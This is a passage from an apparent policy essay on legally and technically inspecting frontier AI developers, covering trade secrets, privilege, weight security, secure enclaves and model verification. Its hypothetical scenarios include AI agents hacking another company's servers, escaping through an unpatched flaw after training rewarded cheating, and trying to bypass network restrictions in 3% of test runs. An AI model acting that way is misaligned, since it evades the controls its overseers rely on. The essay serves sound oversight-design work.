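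The main American rule is a criminal law usually called the Trade Secrets Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets, processes or "style of work" without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The Act expressly covers what employees learn from an examination or investigation, which implies that they will see such information. It does not generally cover state officials or private auditors, so an AI inspection law would need to give them their own duty of secrecy. Because the Act punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", Congress could also specify in the inspection law which agencies may receive a developer's records and what the public may read.

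A journalist could also request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. The leading case on this exemption is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country received in food-stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the release because it would not cause the shops "substantial competitive harm". The justices rejected that test and held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

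Developers would easily pass this test. A log showing that managers ignored an alarm could qualify as readily as one describing a training method, because the company would not have to show that publication would cause substantial harm. The exemption lets an agency withhold such a log without requiring it to, but an official who releases it without other legal authority may violate the Trade Secrets Act. If legislators want the public to learn what inspectors find, the inspection law has to provide for publication.

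### When publication is a taking

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish such data and to use it in assessing competitors' products.

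The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so publishing data submitted then would not be a taking. From then until September 1978 the law let companies label their data as trade secrets and guaranteed confidentiality, so publishing data from those years could require compensation. The Court saw no taking for data submitted later, because companies knew the agency might publish it and submitted it in return for the right to sell a pesticide.

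The rules from 1972 to 1978 are a warning against leaving trade secrets undefined. Congress let companies label material as trade secrets without defining the term, and courts read it broadly enough to include safety data, so the agency could not publish much of the evidence behind its own decisions. In 1978 Congress opened health, safety and environmental data to the public even where it revealed trade secrets. Details of manufacturing processes stayed confidential unless the agency found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

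An AI law could similarly allow publication of test results and the causes of incidents but not of training methods. The law would be easier to defend legally if it offered developers a licence in return, because Monsanto received something in exchange for its data. However, Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether the government can make a company give up its secrets as a condition of a licence.

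Only one court appears to have struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Musser points out that the Massachusetts law, unlike the pesticide law, had no procedure for compensating the companies. The pesticide law sent disputes over payment to arbitration first. He recommends that AI laws include a similar procedure, which would make courts less likely to strike down a whole statute over one disputed secret.

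The first such challenge from an AI company, xAI's suit against California's AB 2013, has gone badly so far. The law requires developers to publish a high-level description of their training data, and xAI claims that it took the company's trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's criticism of xAI's "generalized, abstract" claims, although the judge accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets. xAI appealed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, which does not help xAI's case. A demand to publish full test logs would threaten trade secrets much more seriously, and a developer would probably have better arguments against it.

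### An incident review run by lawyers

Legal privilege protects communications with lawyers, but not the facts discussed in them. The leading American case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers and interviewed staff, and the tax authority demanded the answers and the interview notes. The Supreme Court held that privilege covered communications between employees, including junior staff, and the company's lawyers. But the authority could still question the employees about what had happened, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them.

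Privilege is narrower in EU competition law. In *AM & S v Commission* (1982), the European Court of Justice limited it to communications made for the client's defence with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, so a memo from a San Francisco law firm would not be privileged in a Commission investigation. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), officials had copied emails between a manager and the company's own competition lawyer during an inspection in Manchester. The court held that the emails were not privileged, because a lawyer who is an employee is not sufficiently independent of the company.

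Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers during a test. The developer's head lawyer hires an American law firm, which interviews 20 engineers and hires a security company to reconstruct the attack. The table shows what an inspector with power to demand the relevant records could probably get. It assumes that the EU's courts would apply their competition rulings to the AI Act, though they might not.

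| Material | American inspector | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts, alerts, tickets and staff messages | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers' own knowledge of events | Yes, if the inspector can compel interviews | Through questions to the company |
| Email asking an in-house lawyer for legal advice | No | Yes |
| The American law firm's interview notes | No | Probably |
| The security company's report | Depends on its purpose | Probably |
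| The decision to resume testing | Yes, without any legal advice | Yes |

Sending an existing log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged. The security company's report is the hardest item, because American law also protects documents prepared for expected litigation. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing. The judge found that Mandiant, which already worked for the bank, would have produced much the same report without a lawsuit. The retailer Target ran two investigations of a data breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers. In 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the lawyers' material, partly because those suing could get facts from the other investigation.

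An AI law could require what Target did voluntarily. The developer would have to write a factual report on every serious incident, covering the sequence of events, the alerts and the decisions, and could not claim privilege over it. Its lawyers could still give confidential advice on whether the company was liable. An independent person would need to settle disputes about whether particular documents are privileged. In European cartel inspections, for example, officials can put a disputed document in a sealed envelope until a court decides whether they may read it.

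### Self-incrimination

European companies have limited protection against self-incrimination, while American companies have none. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand documents and factual answers from a company but could not make it admit an infringement. Under that rule, the Commission could require a developer to say who saw an alert and what they did next, but not whether the company had broken the rules on reducing systemic risk.

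If an American engineer refuses to answer incriminating questions, the government can compel the answers by granting immunity, which is a promise not to use the answers, or evidence derived from them, against the engineer. This is worthwhile if the inspector mainly wants to prevent another incident, but it can ruin a prosecution. Oliver North, a White House official in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. An AI inspectorate should therefore consult prosecutors before it offers immunity to anyone senior.

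### Users, customers and governments

Some safety records contain other people's secrets. Chat logs may include details of users' medical problems or private messages, and a transcript of an AI agent hacking into a system may include the victim's passwords.

EU data protection law lets a company disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the authority should ask for no more than it needs. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers can give the government without a warrant, and how far it covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. An inspector who wanted to read identifiable users' chats would be wise to get a warrant.

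An inspector would often not need to know who the users were. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order. An inspector checking how often a model helped with dangerous requests would probably need a far smaller sample. Removing names does not fully protect users, because people describe themselves in their messages. Inspectors should therefore read the sample on the developer's systems. Records of internal tests raise fewer privacy problems because they usually involve no real users.

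Confidentiality contracts are a weaker obstacle. A developer cannot escape a legal demand by promising to keep a customer's files secret, and these contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. The inspector should let the developer warn the customer, unless the warning would endanger the inquiry, and should keep the customer's information out of the public report.

When a developer's customer is a government, secrecy laws may apply as well as the contract. If a developer adapted a model for an intelligence agency, an inspector would need security clearance and probably the agency's permission to read the test results. Some governments can also block an inspector directly. Australia's Attorney-General, for example, can issue a certificate to withhold information from the Ombudsman. Article 78 of the EU AI Act restricts inspectors less when police, immigration or asylum authorities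 develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves. The technical documentation stays on the authorities' premises, but inspectors with the right clearance must be able to see it immediately or obtain a copy. Legislators could use the same arrangement for developers' classified work, so that a defence contract wouldn't exempt a model from oversight.

### Whether staff would write less down

Developers could object that engineers will stop recording their worries if an inspector can read them. The objection is serious because an inspector would rely heavily on those records.

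Evidence in the U.S. government's search monopoly case against Google showed that the company had for years let many internal chats disappear after 24 hours, and that employees copied lawyers into ordinary business emails. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta said he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google was worried about lawsuits and competition regulators, not safety inspectors, but it is also a frontier AI developer, so an inspector could encounter the same practices.

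The habit extends to security incidents. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. It found that lawyers trying to preserve privilege often discouraged investigators from writing reports or recommending improvements, and restricted who could read the findings. Companies therefore learned less from their own breaches. The lawyers mainly feared that plaintiffs would use the reports in court.

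Publication can also change what people say. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared discussions before and after the change and found that less experienced members brought more data to meetings afterwards, but also followed the chairman more closely and took less part in debate. However, a British parliamentary committee that reviewed the Freedom of Information Act in 2012 could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had made officials less candid.

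None of this measures what happens when an inspector reads messages and keeps them confidential. I expect some loss of candour, but less than publication or the threat of a lawsuit would cause. Inspections can also improve record-keeping, as they often did in Californian workplaces. Computers record agents' transcripts and network alerts automatically, so nervous staff can't leave them out, although someone can delete them.

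A duty to keep records would help with the decisions that matter most. If staff let a test continue after an alarm, for instance, the law could require them to record who made the decision, what they knew and why they chose to continue. It could also ban disappearing messages in teams that handle incidents. It should not require a record of every conversation, because that would be expensive and staff would probably start having their frank conversations outside the office.

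Legislators could also limit how others use what an inspector collects. American law allows banks to give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing privilege against anyone else, and people suing over an air crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence. Similar rules for AI would give developers less reason to avoid putting incident reviews in writing. They would also withhold evidence that victims might need, so the protection should cover the inspector's report and the company's voluntary analysis but leave the underlying logs available to courts.

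Confidential reporting is an alternative for people who won't put a concern in writing at work. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976. This suggests that people will describe their errors if the organisation that receives the reports is separate from the one that imposes penalties, although the total doesn't show how many mistakes go unreported.

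### Publishing an inspector's report

The authority needs the full report and the evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues want a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, to receive the unredacted version of an audit, while the public gets a summary or redacted copy. A statutory inspector should always send the regulator the unredacted version. The board should also get a copy, because directors may not know what staff told the inspector, but the inspector should first remove the names of confidential sources.

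The law should set a deadline for the public version, perhaps 60 days after the full report. Before then, the company could correct factual errors and propose redactions to particular passages. Each redaction should leave a visible mark in the text, with its legal ground and a short reason. The reason should be specific, such as "describes how the company filters training data, which competitors do not know", rather than just "trade secret".

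The permitted grounds for redaction need careful drafting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their own transparency reports on grounds that include protecting "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could cite that phrase to redact the fact that a safeguard had failed. Some details of safeguards need protection, however. Musser warns that even high-level information about how a company collects data can help someone plant harmful material in that data. The better rule is to withhold details that would help an attacker or a competitor but always publish whether the safeguard worked.

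That distinction will often be difficult to draw. A person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The companies' attempts to control embedded evaluators' reports show how hard they may fight over what counts as secret. Neither the company nor the inspector should have the final say, because the company has an interest in secrecy and an inspector may be too keen to publish a striking finding or too anxious to avoid a lawsuit.

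When the AI Office investigates an AI system under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the company under investigation may want to see the office's evidence. If the two sides cannot agree on how to protect business secrets, the office sets the terms itself, because the Omnibus does not provide a neutral person for these investigations. The office may also reveal whatever is necessary to prove an infringement. It must publish its decisions, including those that close a case without finding a breach, and give the company's name, the main content and any penalty, with regard for confidential information. This does not amount to publishing an inspection report.

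European competition law has a better model in the hearing officer, who works outside the department running the investigation and rules on disputes over confidentiality. A company can challenge the ruling in court before the Commission discloses the information. An AI inspectorate could appoint a retired judge to this role, with a technical adviser, and require a decision within 30 days. The inspector would publish the undisputed parts of the report in the meantime, so that an argument over one paragraph did not delay the rest.

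Suppose a reviewer finds that an agent escaped through an unpatched software flaw, that staff saw an alarm and let the test continue, and that the training method had encouraged the agent to cheat. The reviewer could withhold the details of the flaw until the company fixed it and keep the exact training method secret. The report should still disclose that the training encouraged cheating and that staff let the test continue despite the alarm. The public version could omit junior employees' names but should include the job titles of the people who made the decision.

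## How model weights could be inspected without being copied

An AI inspection law modelled on Ofcom's powers could let officials copy model weights as well as logs, even though nobody can recall a stolen copy. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites that leak as irreversible and warns that thieves can get round otherwise comprehensive security if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. An inspectorate that covered the whole industry might hold several companies' models in one building, which would make it a more attractive target than any single developer.

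Weights are also easy to carry. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the weights of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter open model, at 1.56 terabytes. They would fit on one portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send them out in about three and a half hours. If a test room's outgoing connection were limited to one gigabyte a day, sending the weights would take more than four years, but inspectors could still send out many transcripts.

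Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would do little for security and seriously disrupt legitimate work. Disruption is less of a concern in an inspection room, because inspectors mostly need text and test scores.

### Security levels and visitors

RAND's 2024 study introduced the five-level security scale that the industry now uses. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop and comes with suggested measures. Some of these measures would directly affect a visiting inspector.

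| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A measure that affects visitors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The company logs access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Data centres restrict and log visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Users reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | No devices near the weights, and no third-party access |
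| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, with everyone supervised |

RAND meant the levels as a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A nonprofit group has since begun to write a standard for that level. It published a preliminary draft in March, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with input from security staff at several frontier developers. The standard is meant to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029, and it does not bind any of them.

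Developers' own commitments use similar ideas. In the Frontier Safety Framework it published in February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security levels based on RAND's for models with particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Developers may not always be this careful in practice. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A developer that cites security to keep an inspector out should have to show that its own employees follow the same rules.

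Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter the secure area unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a constant escort, who logs their activity. The draft also bans wireless devices from the area. An inspector could work under these rules, but RAND's SL4 measure against third-party access would need an exception for officials.

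Two other rules in the draft would cause more difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the zone that holds the weights, where every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs, so an inspector who noticed something odd inside a model could not write and run a new experiment on the spot. The draft also requires developers to screen all outside data, including test prompts, for attacks and to have a person review at least a sample of what gets flagged. Many of the prompts in a hacking test would look like attacks, so the developer's staff could read the questions the inspector most wanted to keep secret. Security staff who have no part in training the model should therefore do the screening, with an inspector watching.

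Public inspectors could have an advantage in vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states, and consider whether governments need to help. An AI inspectorate could use government clearances, as inspectors of intelligence agencies do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recommends that the regulator set up its own personnel and information security before licensing begins, partly to protect competition between companies.

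### Reading records and running tests

Inspectors who only read records have no contact with the weights, but they can still learn valuable secrets. In a follow-up to its 2024 study, RAND considers how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, which makes them much harder to contain than one huge file of weights. An inspector could remember a training technique from a single page and later take a job with a competitor.

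A developer should therefore be able to keep its most sensitive records on site and limit who reads them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI model summarise what is too sensitive to share. If the developer ran the model, the developer could influence the summaries, so inspectors would need to compare a sample of them with the originals.

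The obvious way to cheat at this stage is to remove or edit a record. Developers could make that harder by sending the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of their logs every day. This is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct a log from its fingerprint. Inspectors who read the log a year later could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the log since the fingerprint was sent, though not that the log was accurate in the first place.

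Inspectors could type their own prompts at a company terminal on site, with an escort beside them, to see how the model behaves in situations the company never tested. The main thing that could leak is a dangerous answer, such as working instructions for an attack. One day of typing would produce far too little text for a competitor to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

The developer could cheat by connecting the terminal to a safer model, giving the model hidden instructions to be careful, or filtering the answers before they reach the screen. It would also see every question, and could train later models to answer those questions well.

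Inspectors can examine more of the model while staying further from the weights if the developer's staff run the tests for them, as Ofcom can require of online services. Staff could run an approved program in the protected zone and bring out measurements of the model's internal workings, which a person typing at a terminal would never see. These measurements could reveal something about the model's design, so the inspectors and the developer would have to agree in advance which ones may leave the zone.

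Staff might run a different test or report only the best of several attempts. Inspectors can make this difficult by randomizing the task order in the room and including some tasks whose results they already know. They should also require that the machine record every run, including those that staff stop early.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment in which an examiner can run tests on a model but cannot take it away. It can also hide the examiner's questions from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which uses them to prove that it is genuine. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip then produces an attestation, which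 is a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded.

Each side checks the attestation against the software it agreed to. If they match, the developer sends the weights to the enclave and the examiner sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues tried this in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied questions from a reserve set that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions itself, and its staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private prompts about content harmful in Singapore. A similar trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, used GPT-2, an old public model, and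 only five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot was an advance because both the model and the questions were worth protecting.

But it did not meet all the researchers' conditions. They had wanted Google's model to run only on open-source components, so that AVERI could check that no hidden code was sending its questions out. That would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published code.

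A more basic weakness is that Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, and its services signed and checked the attestation. The protection is supposed to hold unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire against the user, but a cloud provider that is also the company under inspection already has a reason to cheat. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software used in the pilot, so a trial by a sceptical public body would be stronger evidence.

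Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the enclave's protections. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. On Intel machines they could also forge attestations. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks. If the developer hosted the enclave, it could attack the machine to read the inspector's questions. If the inspectorate hosted it, a disloyal official could try to steal the weights. A locked room in a neutral data centre, where neither side may approach the machine alone, would be safer for both.

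The cost depends heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave that could not use graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip, and took about 110 times as long. They also had to compress the model to fit, which probably explains much of the drop in its score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 51%. An inspector who tested a compressed model might therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one people use.

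Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% for using them, but that figure comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, not their pilot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption could still cause unacceptable delays for some uses. Model size is a more immediate problem, because the pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model as large as Kimi K3 would need about 20 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues list linking many protected chips together as their next step.

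In their experience, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. An inspection law could help by setting standard terms and deadlines for reviewing test software, so that inspectors would not have to negotiate a new contract for each visit.

### Holding a copy

With a copy of the weights, inspectors could run unlimited tests, retrain the model to see what its safeguards were hiding, and work without the developer watching. Trask and colleagues point out that many evaluators need direct access to weights for their most demanding tests, such as examining a model's internal calculations. Those who get it tend to have close relationships with the developer. Even if inspectors received a copy, the developer could still cheat by handing over the wrong file.

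Inspectors who fear that a company will delete or alter a model can preserve it without removing it. Staff would encrypt a copy, lock it in the developer's own vault and split the key, so that neither the company nor the inspectorate could open the file alone. The SL5 draft already recommends splitting keys for sensitive operations on weights. If OpenAI had split the key to the model it encrypted after the attack on Hugging Face, an inspector could have been confident months later that the file had not changed, and a court could have settled any dispute over whether to open it.

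This makes it hard to justify an ordinary power to seize weights. Inspectors might still need to remove them if the developer was about to move the only copy abroad, or if its security had collapsed. A law could require a judge's approval in such cases and assign storage of the weights to a body that already protects comparable secrets.

### Is it the same model?

A developer could pass every test by giving inspectors a model that nobody uses. The simplest safeguard is to compare the fingerprint of the weights under test with that of the weights in service. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave calculates this fingerprint once at start-up and attaches it to later attestations, so that a user can compare it with the expected value. The hardware has to sign the fingerprint, because a developer's own software could display the right one while running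 different weights.

A developer can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by altering its standing instructions, filtering its answers or adjusting its calculations as it runs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outsiders generally cannot identify such changes from the model's answers alone. It proposes that the hardware also attest to the settings in force, and that developers keep a signed log of every change to them. An inspector could then see, for example, whether the developer had loosened a filter after a visit.

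Harmless changes can also produce a mismatch. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one. Their system publishes each test result alongside the fingerprint of the tested model. When a user later opens a session, the enclave checks that it has loaded the same model and stops if it has not.

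All of this requires the developer to run its everyday service on hardware that can produce attestations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites, as a somewhat encouraging example, a Microsoft service that does so and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved. But a developer could use such hardware for the inspector's session and other machines for everyone else.

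Surprise checks would make it risky for a developer to serve a different model from the one it declared. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model. An auditor then uses the service like any other customer and reveals who they are only after receiving an answer. The developer must prove that the declared model produced that answer, using data it saved at the time, about one kilobyte per token. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the work of checking by recalculating only selected parts of the model in an enclave. This could suit frontier models too large to fit in one.

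These are research designs. They make it easier to check a public service than a model that only employees use. To check an internal model, inspectors would need ordinary staff accounts whose activity the company could not tell apart from its own engineers' activity.

### Managed access in arms control

Inspectors have worked at sites that hold secrets for decades under treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. Both kinds of treaty use managed access, in which agreed limits on an inspection let inspectors check a fact without learning unrelated secrets.

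Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can cancel an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. The state must let the team onto the site within 108 hours of its arrival.

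Once inspectors are there, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. It can also have inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to part of a site. But if it withholds full access to a building or container, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing there breaches the treaty.

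The Additional Protocol, which most countries have agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the agency's inspectors broader access to check for undeclared nuclear activities. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone make a weapon, but the agency must still be able to obtain credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a state cannot admit inspectors to certain places where they want to take environmental samples, it must try to meet their needs at a nearby location or by other means.

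An AI law could adopt the same principle, giving a developer some say in how it demonstrates a fact but no right to withhold the answer. The two-hour rule would suit inspectors based at a developer's offices, who could ask to see a particular team's systems before anyone had time to alter them.

The notice periods would be far too long without an order to preserve evidence. A developer can transfer a model to another data centre overnight, whereas a chemical plant or reactor cannot be moved in 12 hours. A plant or reactor may also leave traces that a swab can detect much later, but a properly deleted file may leave none outside the logs. The 108 hours that a state may take before admitting a chemical weapons team would give a dishonest company time to rewrite those logs.

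The limits on sampling are also difficult to apply to AI models. A laboratory can report whether a sample contains sarin without revealing what else the plant makes, because everyone agrees on what sarin is and how to detect it. There is no agreed list of forbidden model behaviours and no standard test for most of them. An inspector restricted to a few yes-or-no questions could easily miss something dangerous that nobody had thought to list.

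Covering equipment works when the secret is separate from the thing under inspection, but model weights are both. Nuclear disarmament is a closer parallel, because inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Britain and Norway developed a device that measured the object's radiation and showed only whether it passed. Each country had to trust that the device neither leaked the design nor gave a false result, and secure enclaves have essentially the same problem.

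A national AI inspectorate would have an important advantage over a treaty organisation because it could fine a developer that obstructed inspectors, get a warrant, or suspend the developer's licence if the law required one. When a state obstructs treaty inspectors, other governments have to decide how to respond, and they may be reluctant to act. Treaty inspection procedures have also been tested less than their detailed rules suggest. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so the procedure was never used against a government that members suspected of cheating.

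### A day on site: an illustration

The company, figures and law in this example of an inspection are fictional. A developer has told its regulator that a new coding agent, which only its employees use, tries to get round network restrictions in fewer than 1% of test runs. The inspectorate wants to check this claim.

At nine on Tuesday morning the inspectorate sends the company a notice naming the model, the claim, the records it wants to see and the four inspectors. The inspectors will enter in 24 hours, but the company must immediately stop deleting relevant logs and leave the model unchanged. By ten the company has sent fingerprints of the weights, the model's settings and the logs. All four inspectors have government clearances, and the company had a chance to object to them months earlier, when the inspectorate put them on its list.

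On Wednesday the inspectors leave their phones, watches and laptops in lockers at reception. They carry paper notebooks with numbered pages and one encrypted drive containing 600 new test tasks. A company security officer who had no role in training the model scans the drive on a computer with no network connection, while an inspector watches. A month ago, the two sides approved the program that will run the tasks.

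At the opening meeting, the company explains what it has covered up or switched off, including customer names and the screens of an unrelated project. The lead inspector accepts this, then picks three of the servers where employees use the agent. Each server's hardware signs a fingerprint of the model it is running. Two of the fingerprints match Tuesday's. The third server has a compressed version of the model, so the inspectors ask staff to run some of the tasks on that version as well.

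Testing starts at half past ten. The inspectors roll dice to set the order of the tasks and mix in 50 old tasks whose results the company has already reported. Employees start each batch while two inspectors watch, and the machine logs every run. The old tasks produce much the same results as before, which suggests the company has set up the test properly. Meanwhile, the other two inspectors read the records behind the company's original claim and interview the engineer who approved it.

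By two o'clock the agent has tried to bypass the restrictions in 19 of the 600 new runs, or about 3%. The inspectors spend the next hour typing their own follow-up prompts at a company terminal, with an escort beside them. One answer contains a working method for breaking into a common type of server. An inspector writes down the time and the type of answer but does not copy the method.

The company refuses to show the agent's standing instructions because they reveal how it divides up long tasks. The law lets the company limit such material to one reader, so the lead inspector reads the instructions alone with a company lawyer present. She records only that they do not mention tests or inspectors.

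The second dispute affects the result. The company argues that in 11 of the 19 runs the agent was just diagnosing a faulty connection. If those runs didn't count, the rate would be 1.3%, and with only 600 runs, chance could easily explain the difference from the company's 1%. The inspectors read the 11 transcripts and disagree. Because the two sides can't agree, they put the transcripts on an encrypted drive, split the key between them and lock the drive in the company's safe for a neutral reviewer.

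At five the security officer checks the inspectors' notebooks. He may mark a passage that he thinks reveals a trade secret, but he may not remove it. He marks half a page about the agent's training. The inspectors seal that page in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, both sides record the number, and the bag goes into the safe with the drive.

The lead inspector and the company's representative sign a list of everything leaving the building: the notebooks, a table of test scores and the attestations. The inspectors wipe their own drive in front of the security officer, collect their phones and leave shortly before six. The order to preserve the model and its logs stays in force until the reviewer rules on the 11 transcripts and the half page of notes.
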